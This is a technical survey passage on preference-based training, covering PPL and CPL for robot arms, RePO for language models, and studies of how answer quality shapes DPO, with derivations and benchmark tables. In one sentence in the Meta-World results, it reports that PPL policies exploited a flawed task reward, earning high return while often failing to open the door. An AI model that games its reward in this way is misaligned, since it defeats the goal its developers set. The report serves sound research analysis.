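A case with one later decision is easy to check. Suppose the robot will choose between two actions, with no discount. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\mu$ gives them 0.5 each. The divergence is

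$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx0.51$$

so following $\mu$ should cost $0.51\alpha$. To confirm this directly, let $\alpha=1$. Odds of nine to one mean that the better action is worth $\log9\approx2.20$ points more than the other, whose value we can set to 0. The optimal policy then earns 1.98 points on average plus a bonus of 0.33 for variety, and $\mu$ earns 1.10 plus 0.69. The totals are 2.30 and 1.79, which differ by 0.51.

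The bonus has the odd effect of penalizing a policy that always takes the better action. Such a policy would score 2.20 points but get no bonus because it is too predictable, so its penalty under the theorem is 0.11.

Subtracting the cost of later deviations from the optimal advantage gives the negative regret:

$$Q^\mu(s,a)-V^*(s)=\alpha\big[\log\pi^*(a\mid s)-D_\mu(s,a)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains only policies and the states that $\mu$ visits. PPL replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, sums the scores over each segment and fits the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model.

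At the fork from the previous section, labelling the trajectories lets one policy explain both sets of verdicts. Let $\alpha=5$, and suppose the values of 20, 10 and 5 points include the bonus. The optimal policy takes the bridge 88 per cent of the time. The clumsy policy loses 15 points through its later mistakes on the bridge, so its $D_\mu$ there is 3. The bridge scores 10 points higher than the road in the skilled policy's comparisons and 5 points lower in the clumsy policy's. Both differences match the verdicts, so a nonexistent wind is no longer needed to explain them.

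### What the stored probabilities change

Computing $D_\mu$ exactly would mean running the source policy many times from every recorded step. Cho and colleagues look only at the next $L$ steps, drop the discount, average the terms instead of adding them up, and treat the recorded segment as the only run. Apart from the factor $\alpha$, the score of a segment $\zeta$ becomes

$$S(\zeta)=\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log\frac{\pi(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})}{\mu(a_{t+l}\mid s_{t+l})}\Big]$$

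where $\pi$ is the policy in training. The source's probabilities do not depend on $\pi$, so we can separate them out. Let $c(\zeta)$ be the sum of all the $\frac1L\log\mu$ terms and $F_\pi(\zeta)$ everything else, so that $S=F_\pi-c$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\alpha\big[F_\pi(\zeta^+)-F_\pi(\zeta^-)\big]-\alpha\big[c(\zeta^+)-c(\zeta^-)\big]$$

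For each pair, the second bracket is a fixed offset inside the logistic function. Each training step raises $F_\pi(\zeta^+)$ and lowers $F_\pi(\zeta^-)$ with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. The offset changes that strength but not the direction of the step.

Suppose $F_\pi$ is equal for the two segments. If their sources were equally confident in their actions, the offset is zero and the strength is 0.5. If the preferred segment's source was more confident, by enough to make $m=-2$, the strength is 0.88. If the rejected segment's source was more confident by the same amount, the strength is 0.12. The same verdict counts about seven times as much in the second case as in the third.

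Cho and colleagues also write the loss with the full KL divergence at each later step, instead of only the log-ratio for the recorded action. In that form the labels do affect the direction. They pull the policy towards the source's distribution over actions in preferred segments and push it away in rejected ones. Computing this loss requires that whole distribution, rather than just the one probability per recorded action that the sampled form uses.

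Looking ahead changes the loss even without any labels. In the sampled form, each action has weight 1 in its own term and weight $1/L$ in the look-ahead terms of up to $L$ earlier steps. With $L=10$, the total weight is 1 for the first action in a segment, 1.5 for the sixth, and 2 for the eleventh and all later ones. Without the stored probabilities, PPL's loss is therefore close to CPL's loss with $\alpha$ doubled, and it equals CPL's loss when $L=0$.

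Because the approximation reuses the recorded segment, it also loses the theory's ability to account for mistakes made after the segment ends. The clips at the fork stop before the clumsy robot falls, so the practical loss treats them just as CPL does. It can help only when the source's mistakes occur within the clip.

### Tests on robot-arm tasks

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six Meta-World tasks. For the homogeneous data they recorded policies that succeeded about half the time, and for the heterogeneous data they mixed in recordings of policies that succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. All segments were 64 steps long. In the "dense" datasets they compared every segment with every other, and in the "sparse" ones they used each segment in only one comparison.

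The table gives success rates for the sparse data, averaged over four runs. P-IQL learns a reward model from the comparisons, then uses an offline algorithm to train a policy on that model.

| Task | CPL, homogeneous | P-IQL, homogeneous | PPL, homogeneous | CPL, heterogeneous | P-IQL, heterogeneous | PPL, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 26.5% | 72.4% | 87.2% | 18.0% | 48.0% | 83.8% |
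| Pressing a button | 63.7% | 74.5% | 87.3% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 83.5% |
| Opening a door | 28.5% | 58.5% | 49.3% | 18.5% | 44.1% | 34.3% |
| Opening a drawer | 50.1% | 51.4% | 68.5% | 32.1% | 47.5% | 60.8% |
| Sliding a plate | 65.1% | 76.3% | 64.0% | 67.3% | 72.0% | 71.2% |
| Sweeping | 72.9% | 79.0% | 73.9% | 55.5% | 64.3% | 63.3% |
| Average | 51.1% | 68.7% | 71.7% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 66.2% |

PPL has the best average in both halves of the table, with about 6 per cent as many parameters as P-IQL. But P-IQL wins three of the six tasks on each kind of data. On the door-opening task, it also beat PPL on all four dense datasets, by 6 to 10 percentage points. PPL's policies there earned the highest return of any method but still often failed to open the door, which Cho and colleagues attribute to a badly designed task reward that a policy can exploit. Much of PPL's lead comes from the bin-picking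 task. Without that task, its average lead over P-IQL on the heterogeneous sparse data shrinks from 8.3 points to 2.8.

PPL's lead over CPL is much larger, but most of it doesn't come from the labels separating skilled sources from clumsy ones. Most of the lead remains when every source has about the same skill. On the sparse data, PPL leads by 20.6 points with homogeneous sources and 25.8 with heterogeneous ones. On the dense data, it leads by 17.3 and 23.4. Mixing the sources adds only 5 or 6 points.

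Results on Hejna and colleagues' original datasets support the same conclusion. Those recordings also came from policies that succeeded about half the time, yet PPL only slightly outperformed a rerun of CPL, averaging 65.0 per cent against 64.0 on the dense version and 63.1 against 61.9 on the sparse version. So CPL does badly on the new homogeneous data for some other reason. One possible reason is that Hejna and colleagues cut the recordings short after a success, while Cho and colleagues kept the rest. Another is that the new verdicts may be noisier, because the program that supplied them did not get the extra training that Hejna and colleagues had given theirs.

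PPL did better on sparse data than on dense data. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that PPL benefits more from a wider range of behaviour than from extra comparisons of the same segments. That is probably right, but the benefit is not unique to PPL, since P-IQL's average was also about 6 points higher on sparse data for both kinds of source.

### Who gave the verdicts

A program, rather than human raters, judged all of these segments. It used what Cho and colleagues call estimated regret, calculated with a policy that had learned to succeed every time. If the program did score regret, the test favours PPL, because the judgments then follow the model that PPL assumes. The test would show that PPL works if raters judge by regret, but not whether they do.

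The new preference labels may instead measure optimal advantage, since Cho and colleagues say they followed Hejna and colleagues' labelling procedure, which scored segments that way. If so, the labels fit CPL's assumption, the data contain no likelihood mismatch to correct, and PPL's better results must have another cause, possibly the heavier weight on later actions.

### Replacing the true labels

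PPL and CPL differ in both their labels and their loss, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the labels. A cleaner test keeps the look-ahead and replaces the true labels with *pseudo-labels*, which assume that each segment came from a policy certain to take the recorded actions. The logarithm of a probability of 1 is zero, so pseudo-labels remove the offset in the sampled form. A developer would also have to use pseudo-labels for old recordings whose source is unknown.

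Pseudo-labels reduced the average success rate only slightly on the homogeneous data but left a large gap on the heterogeneous data. Cho and colleagues show this in learning curves without numbers, but it is the best evidence that source labels help with robots, because the effect appears where the theory predicts it.

It is unclear what the labels contributed, however. Robot controllers usually draw their actions from a bell curve around a preferred action. The average log-probability of these draws depends on how wide the curve is, not on how good the preferred action is. A skilled source and a clumsy one with equally wide curves would have the same average offset, so in the sampled form the labels would carry almost no information about skill. They could still carry some if the less trained policies acted more randomly.

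The full form avoids this problem because it compares the policy in training with the source's preferred action in every state. It also gives a clearer picture of what the source would have done, since each recorded action is a single draw with deliberately added noise, while the full form uses the source's whole distribution. But that benefit should also exist on homogeneous data, where the pseudo-labels do little harm.

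Shuffling the true labels among the segments would have been a useful further control. The loss would keep the same set of offsets but apply them to the wrong segments, so any remaining benefit could not come from knowing which policy generated each segment.

A program that learns online already knows which policy produced each segment, because it runs the policies itself. Cho and colleagues trained PPL from scratch on five tasks, pairing a segment from the newest policy with one from a policy chosen at random from the last 25. PPL matched PEBBLE's average success with 8.8 per cent of the parameters, even though PEBBLE began with a stage of unsupervised practice. The online version was sensitive to which segments were compared. Cho and colleagues did not run it without labels, so the result is evidence for the method as a whole and does not isolate the effect of the labels.

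### Source labels for language models

Kim and colleagues adapted PPL to language models as *Regret-based Preference Optimization* (RePO). The theorem has the same form as before, but a penalty for moving away from the reference model replaces the bonus for varied actions. The first term of the score therefore becomes $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as in DPO. For a text with $T$ tokens, the practical score is

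$$\sum_{t<T}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{t+l}\mid x,y_{<t+l})}{\mu(y_{t+l}\mid x,y_{<t+l})}\Big]$$

so each token looks ahead to the end of the answer.

The theoretical case is weaker here than for robots, because the judges compared complete answers, for which regret and reward imply the same preferences if each answer counts as one action. RePO differs from DPO because it adds up regret token by token, so a poor late token counts against every token before it. Nothing suggests that judges reading a finished answer evaluate it this way.

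In RePO, as in PPL, the source's probabilities $\mu$ enter only as an offset, and the look-ahead changes the weights of the tokens. The change is larger than in PPL because a token near the end has few later tokens to share the average with. In an answer of 500 tokens, the first token has a weight of 1, the middle one about 1.7 and the last one about 7.8. RePO therefore gives the most weight to the end of an answer, with or without source labels.

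Kim and colleagues had four Qwen models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, answer each of 16,000 prompts, and saved the probability of every token. They used GPT-5-mini, a commercial language model, to grade the answers, then paired the best answer to each prompt with one of the other three at random. The table compares RePO with true labels, RePO with pseudo-labels, DPO, and *Kahneman–Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which scores answers individually as desirable or undesirable instead of in pairs and uses no source labels. AlpacaEval 2 figures are win rates adjusted for length, Arena-Hard figures are win rates against a fixed opponent, and MT-Bench figures are grades out of 10.

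| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4.1 | MT-Bench, judged by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, DPO | 23.9% | 23.4% | 6.00 | 4.81 |
| 1.7B, KTO | 34.7% | 30.4% | 6.92 | 5.32 |
| 1.7B, RePO with pseudo-labels | 35.0% | 26.6% | 6.89 | 5.16 |
| 1.7B, RePO with true labels | 36.6% | 27.1% | 6.88 | 5.43 |
| 4B, DPO | 32.9% | 44.5% | 6.79 | 5.74 |
| 4B, KTO | 52.3% | 63.9% | 8.22 | 6.93 |
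| 4B, RePO with pseudo-labels | 51.7% | 59.9% | 8.18 | 6.97 |
| 4B, RePO with true labels | 55.1% | 60.1% | 8.09 | 6.78 |

Switching from DPO to RePO with pseudo-labels gives the largest gain, raising the 4-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval score by nearly 19 points without any information about the source policy. True labels add another 3.4 points for that model and 1.7 for the smaller one. Each result comes from a single training run, and AlpacaEval has only 805 instructions, so chance in which instructions were chosen could by itself shift each win rate by a point or two. On Arena-Hard, true labels add at most half a point, and they lower both of the larger model's MT-Bench grades.

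KTO beats both versions of RePO on Arena-Hard at both model sizes, and it gets the highest MT-Bench grades when GPT-4.1 is the judge. At 4 billion parameters, RePO beats KTO on AlpacaEval with the true labels but falls slightly behind it with pseudo-labels.

The gain on AlpacaEval may have more to do with length than with skill. For example, a pair might have a preferred answer of 110 tokens and a rejected answer of 100, with $\alpha=1$ and an untrained policy that gives every token a log-probability of −0.3. With pseudo-labels, the look-ahead terms add up to about −33 for the longer answer and −30 for the shorter one, so the pair starts with $m\approx-3$ and a training strength of 0.95. If the shorter answer is preferred instead, $m\approx3$ and the strength is 0.05. Pseudo-labels therefore concentrate training on pairs in which the longer answer is preferred. With true labels, the difference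 cancels if the source gave the tokens the same probabilities as the policy does, and both pairs start at 0.5.

### Mathematics with a single source

For mathematics, Kim and colleagues used one source, a Qwen model specialised in the subject. It wrote eight solutions to each problem in two standard collections, GSM8K and MATH. A program then paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, producing more than 60,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy averaged over five rounds of sampled answers. AMC23 and Minerva contain kinds of problems that were not in the training data.

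| Model and method | GSM8K | MATH | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, DPO | 76.1% | 48.9% | 25.0% | 15.1% |
| 1.7B, KTO | 79.4% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 16.4% |
| 1.7B, RePO with pseudo-labels | 79.2% | 52.3% | 30.5% | 20.0% |
| 1.7B, RePO with true labels | 79.3% | 52.6% | 33.0% | 20.5% |
| 4B, DPO | 87.7% | 56.3% | 35.5% | 24.6% |
| 4B, KTO | 91.7% | 66.7% | 43.5% | 26.8% |
| 4B, RePO with pseudo-labels | 89.5% | 64.0% | 45.0% | 21.4% |
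| 4B, RePO with true labels | 89.4% | 63.8% | 38.0% | 21.7% |

True labels make almost no difference on GSM8K, MATH or Minerva. On AMC23 they raise the small model's score by 2.5 points and lower the large model's by 7. However, AMC23 has only 40 problems, and the large model's scores on it varied by about 8 points from one round to the next. At 4 billion parameters, KTO beats both versions of RePO on every benchmark except AMC23.

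One would expect a small effect with a single source, because there are no other policies to confuse it with. The contrast with the four-source experiment fits the theory, but the two experiments also differ in subject, judges and how pairs were formed. The length effect should also have arisen in mathematics, wherever correct and incorrect solutions differed in length, but true labels did not help much with it there.

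RePO's lead over DPO in mathematics is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues tuned the training settings only for the two versions of RePO, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. The comparison between true labels and pseudo-labels avoids this problem, since both versions used the same settings.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of RePO's benefit comes from the look-ahead. They cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions, including the final answer, and added pairs in which the complete solution beat the shortened one. With these extra pairs, DPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent for the small model and from 85.2 to 88.6 for the large one. RePO's changed by less than half a point. Kim and colleagues conclude that minimising regret already includes a preference for finished solutions. The heavy weight on final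 tokens is a simpler possible explanation, since a model trained with a loss that concentrates on endings would gain less from examples about endings.

Pseudo-labels also work where true labels are awkward to use, such as when a Llama model trains on solutions from a Qwen model. The two models split text into different tokens, so the stored probabilities don't line up with the tokens in training. With pseudo-labels and the same Qwen solutions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model reached 62.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 44.5 for DPO and 61.6 for KTO. For a Llama model already trained to follow instructions, RePO lowered the GSM8K score from 82.0 to 80.4 per cent and raised the MATH score from 42.2 to 46.5.

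### Mixed sources without labels

Independent evidence on source labels is scarce. RePO extends PPL but is not an independent replication, because Taehyun Cho is a joint first author of both papers. In *PAWS*, the closest outside test, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) recorded four versions of a policy at different stages of training for each of ten Meta-World tasks. They mixed the four in equal parts, so their data were at least as varied in skill as Cho and colleagues'.

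With 500 comparisons, CPL succeeded 67.6 per cent of the time on average, and a variant with a KL term, which Taranovic and colleagues describe as related to PPL, succeeded 67.3 per cent of the time. With 50 comparisons, the figures were 42.9 and 42.1 per cent. This shows only that a KL term of this kind does not help by itself. It is not a failed replication of PPL, because Taranovic and colleagues took the variant from Hejna and colleagues' code and give no indication that it used source labels.

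Plain CPL did worse than imitating the preferred segments on Cho and colleagues' heterogeneous data. But on the four-policy mixture, with 500 comparisons, it beat plain imitation of the recordings by 10 points, so mixed skill alone does not make CPL fail. CPL's assumption was correct for the mixture because Taranovic and colleagues derived their verdicts from the best policy's action probabilities, which measure optimal advantage.

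Their own method, PAWS, gets some of the benefit of a source label without having one. It learns a score for each action from the comparisons, adds up the scores over a segment, and imitates every action in the segment with the same weight, $\exp(A(\zeta)/\lambda)$, where $A(\zeta)$ is the total score and $\lambda$ sets how selective the imitation is. With 500 comparisons, PAWS succeeded 78 per cent of the time. Weighting each action by its own score succeeded 67 or 63 per cent of the time, depending on the type of network.

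A whole segment is a better guide because one policy produced all of it. Individual scores are unreliable, but 64 of them together give a fair idea of how good the source was. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on skill being consistent within a segment. If poor behaviour came from independent noise on single actions, they expect weighting each action separately would work better. They did not test PPL with true labels on the same data, which would have shown how much an explicit label adds.

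### Labels as a source of verdicts

A developer who knows enough about the source policies can sometimes rank trajectories without a judge. D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum's 2019 paper *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, starts from a few recorded demonstrations of a task. It trains a policy to imitate them, then runs that policy with increasing amounts of random noise. It ranks a run with 20 per cent random actions above one with 60 per cent, on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. It then fits a reward to these rankings with the Bradley–Terry model and uses that reward to train a new policy that may outperform the original demonstrations.

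D-REX uses the source label in place of a preference judgement, whereas PPL uses it to help interpret one. D-REX needs to know only how much noise each source had, but its rankings are no more reliable than the assumption that more noise makes performance worse. A noisy run sometimes goes well by luck, but more runs can average out these random errors. Noise may also change the behaviour in ways unrelated to the task, and the reward model may then learn to detect noise.

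Training time can serve the same purpose as noise, because a policy usually improves as it learns. Taranovic and colleagues list the average returns of four saved versions of the policy for each of 14 tasks, including four tasks with simulated walking and running robots. The later version had the lower return in three of the 42 pairs of consecutive versions. For Hopper, the return fell from 339 after 30,000 training steps to 289 after 160,000. All three reversals were between neighbouring versions, and the last version was the best of the four in every task, so comparing policies from widely separated stages of training is safer.

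A developer can easily label each answer with the source's probabilities by saving them when the answer is generated. For 32,000 answers of 500 tokens each, one number per token takes about 64 megabytes. The same record provides the denominators for importance weights. The source's name is enough to check whether a reward model has learned to recognise who wrote an answer. Saving the full distribution over a vocabulary as large as the Japanese chatbot's would take about 13 terabytes, so for language models the full form of the loss is practical only if the source model is still available to recompute the distribution.

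## How the quality of the compared answers affects training

A developer building a DPO dataset can look for better preferred answers, worse rejected ones, or a wider gap between the two. Each choice can change which preferences the model infers, and also how quickly and how well training fits a given set of preferences. A benchmark score combines the two effects.

### What one update does

For a single pair, DPO moves the policy's parameters in the direction

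$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big],\qquad m=\beta\log g(x,y^+)-\beta\log g(x,y^-)$$

As in PPL, $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength of the update. It is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, however far apart the answers are in quality, and falls to 0.02 when $m$ reaches 4.

The model learns to write answers like the preferred ones more often and answers like the rejected ones less often. If the data contain no excellent answers, nothing in the loss directly makes such answers more likely. Poor prompts can cause this, as *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out, because a source rarely writes a strong answer to a poor prompt, so even the best of a few samples is weak. Learning to avoid the rejected answers does harm if they are better than what the model usually writes.

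The gap matters because whatever the two answers share cancels in the brackets. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the rejected program returns the smallest number, the update favours choosing the largest. If the rejected program also looks for the largest number but never returns anything below zero, the update concerns only that mistaken limit.

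The effect of training on an answer also depends on which answers it is compared with. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that an update makes an answer more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the current policy predicts, and less likely if it wins fewer. Suppose an answer beats weak opponents 80 per cent of the time and strong ones 30 per cent. Before training, the predicted win rate is 50 per cent, so the first update makes the answer more likely if its opponents are weak and less likely if they are strong. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can fit every pair, training with either set of opponents eventually leads to the same scores, but not if it stops early.

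The theorem treats each answer separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on one pair, a text similar to the preferred answer also became more likely. With many pairs, a lot of the preferred answers became less likely, an effect known as *likelihood displacement*.

### Where training leads

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the policy that minimises the DPO loss when the preferred and rejected answers come independently from distributions $p_+$ and $p_-$:

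$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta=1$ and the reference model writes the rejected answers, the trained policy is exactly $p_+$, the distribution of preferred answers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred answers limits what DPO can achieve. They also argue that the quality of the rejected answers often matters less. If the preferred source almost never writes a certain kind of bad answer, the ratio of its preferred to rejected probability is close to zero, whether the rejected source writes such answers often or very often.

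However, the same formula allows a model to improve on both sources. Suppose a student model writes good, middling and bad answers 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. The preferred source writes them 20, 40 and 40 per cent of the time, and the rejected source 10, 40 and 50 per cent. Imitating the preferred source would make the student much worse. But good answers are twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones, so with $\beta=1$ the best policy under DPO writes good answers 68 per cent of the time. This share rises to 82 per cent with $\beta=0.5$ and to over 99.9 per cent with $\beta=0.1$, a common setting. If the two sources were identical, the student would not change.

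### Evidence for better preferred answers

Pan and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had not yet had preference training. Tülu 3 is a chatbot with openly published training data. They collected five answers to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7 per cent.

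| Preferred and rejected answers | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best over worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best over low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best over medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best over high | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High over worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium over worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low over worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, improving the preferred answers from low to best added 10.7 points, while lowering the rejected answers from high to worst added only 2.9.

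Improving the preferred answers while keeping the rejected ones fixed also widens the quality gap between them, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. With the gap roughly constant, better preferred answers raised the win rate by 7.1 points in one comparison and 8.7 in another. With the preferred answers fixed, widening the average gap from 1.34 to 4.51 reward points raised the win rate by 0.8 points, and widening it from 1.92 to 3.54 raised it by 1.4.

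In another test, the researchers kept the preferred answers fixed and had the current policy write the rejected ones throughout training. In theory, this is close to plain imitation of the preferred answers. Early in training, every pair has a strength of about 0.5. Pushing down random samples from the policy then has no effect on average, because the policy's probabilities must add up to 1. The two methods did score similarly. This form of DPO scored 37.6 per cent on the UltraFeedback prompts and 19.0 per cent on the Open Assistant prompts, while imitation scored 35.8 and 18.7 per cent.

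### Learning from two weak models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than its own answers. In their simplest test, they counted bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 5.9 per answer before training and 4.4 after imitating answers with three headings. After DPO training on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the answer with two headings was preferred instead, and 6.1 when both answers had three.

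The controls show that the model learned "more headings are better" from the direction of the verdicts. It then extrapolated far beyond the data, as the formula suggests for small $\beta$. The same extrapolation that lets a student surpass its sources can also exaggerate a trivial difference.

The effect on general quality was smaller. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model, which raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers instead lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preferences lowered it to 63.2.

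In the main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3. The original data contained answers to 271,000 prompts, with many of the answers coming from much larger models, and having GPT-4o grade them cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used answers from two small models in the same family and always labeled the larger model's answer as preferred. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

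| Training data | Average of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preferences | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair did as well as the original data. The Qwen model that supplied its preferred answers was about as strong as the student overall but much better at competition mathematics, scoring 63.1 on MATH compared with the student's 31.2. Some of the gain may therefore be ordinary learning from a better model. That cannot explain all of it, because the student's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.2 to 36.1, twice the Qwen model's score.

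Always preferring the larger model's answer agreed with GPT-4o's judgement 80.5 per cent of the time. Relabelling the same pairs with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, so the less reliable labels did no visible harm. However, those labels depend only on which model wrote each answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines the resulting bias, which the next section discusses.

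Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier, a logistic regression with $d$ inputs. The student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher, and its parameters move on average in the direction $\theta_c-\theta_r$, the difference between the two teachers' parameters (scaled to length 1). Each teacher's parameters consist of a part that points towards the truth and a part that is error. The better teacher has more of the first part, so the difference points partly towards the truth. Training helps if

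$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\,e_c-e_r\rangle>0$$

where $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student and the teachers align with the truth, and $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their errors. For a student that is right 80 per cent of the time and teachers that are right 70 and 60 per cent of the time, the first term is about 0.096. If the teachers' errors are random and $d=2{,}000$, the second term is typically only about 0.013 in size. Language models trained on similar text may share many errors, so the second term could be much larger for them.

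### Do the two findings conflict?

The two teams' findings mostly concern different conditions. Both teams started from the same Tülu model, but Pan and colleagues' pairs all had clear gaps between the answers. Even at their smallest average gap, 1.34 reward points, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the better answer is preferred 79 per cent of the time. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and found that results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues gaining little from widening an already clear gap. Their weaker data, which preferred low-quality answers to the worst ones, still doubled the starting model's win rate.

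Geng and colleagues found little further gain from improving the preferred answers once their source was as good as the student, while Pan and colleagues found large gains from better preferred answers. Some of this difference may come from the benchmarks. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback test, AlpacaEval 2 accounted for about half of the total gain across five benchmarks, and the GSM8K score rose by only 1.1 points. The data also differed, since Pan and colleagues picked individual answers by their reward, while Geng and colleagues took all the preferred answers in a dataset from one model.

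Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found a similar split by subject in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. In mathematics, training the model with DPO to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions over a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as DPO on checked solutions from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. Taking the preferred solutions from stronger models, while keeping the same source for the rejected ones, helped little in mathematics but steadily improved results in science and programming. This also widened the gap between preferred and rejected solutions, so the test does not show whether the gap or the quality of the preferred solutions mattered.

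A quality gap between the compared answers does not always improve the student. In Geng and colleagues' tests, pairing answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the student worse. Both answers in a pair became less likely during training, and the team suspects that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), preferring a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter one lowered a stronger student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points.

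### How bad should the rejected answer be?

A common practice is to sample several answers to each prompt, then treat the best as preferred and the worst as rejected. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot* that this works less well with many samples. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2 per cent with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9 with 20, and 42.0 with 400.

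To find out why, they drew 200 answers to each prompt and marked seven points in the distribution of rewards: the lowest, the highest, the mean $\mu$, and the points one and two standard deviations ($\sigma$) on either side. Pairing the points every possible way gave 21 datasets. They trained four models on each, and using the answer at $\mu-2\sigma$ as the rejected one generally worked best. The table gives results from repeating the experiment on the Llama model with 400 samples.

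| Rejected answer | Preferred: highest reward | Preferred: $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | – |

When the preferred answer has the highest reward, training works nearly equally well with any rejected answer whose reward is between $\mu-2\sigma$ and the mean. It works less well when the rejected answer is one of the very worst or almost as good as the preferred one. Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five samples as a substitute for an answer at $\mu-2\sigma$. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average only about $1.2\sigma$ below the mean, but that is still within the good range. The worst of four, which Liu and colleagues used for the Japanese chatbot, is also within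 it. The worst of 400 is about $3\sigma$ below the mean, which is outside it.

When the rejected answer was always the worst of five, choosing the preferred answer as the best of a larger number of samples improved all four models, though one declined slightly between 100 and 200 samples. This supports Pan and colleagues' view of the preferred answers.

Cai and colleagues found that the source of rejected answers can matter even when their quality is about the same. They trained Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The preferred answers were always GPT-4o programs that had passed every test, and the rejected answers were programs that had failed at least one. A 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 59.7 to 63.3 per cent when all the rejected programs came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead of a model of its own size.

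The smaller models' programs were less likely under the student's reference policy. To test whether this mattered, Cai and colleagues selected either likely or unlikely failures from the same source. They kept only prompts for which the selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. For one source, training with unlikely failures gave a success rate of 63.1 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent for likely ones. A likely failure often shares most of its features with a correct program, so more of the update cancels out. But the rejected text must still resemble a program. Using gibberish as the rejected answer was hardly better than training on the preferred answers alone, except in the smallest student.

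### Inference or optimisation?

Xiao and colleagues' training losses suggest what went wrong at each end of the range. For pairs with a small reward gap, the loss stopped falling early, so the model had barely learned to tell the answers apart. The model fitted pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward answers best, with the lowest loss, but what it learned from them was less useful on new prompts. Xiao and colleagues call this overfitting and argue that a large difference in reward weakens the learning signal. In DPO, though, the signal depends on the policy's own implied reward, so it weakens only once the policy has learned to separate the pair.

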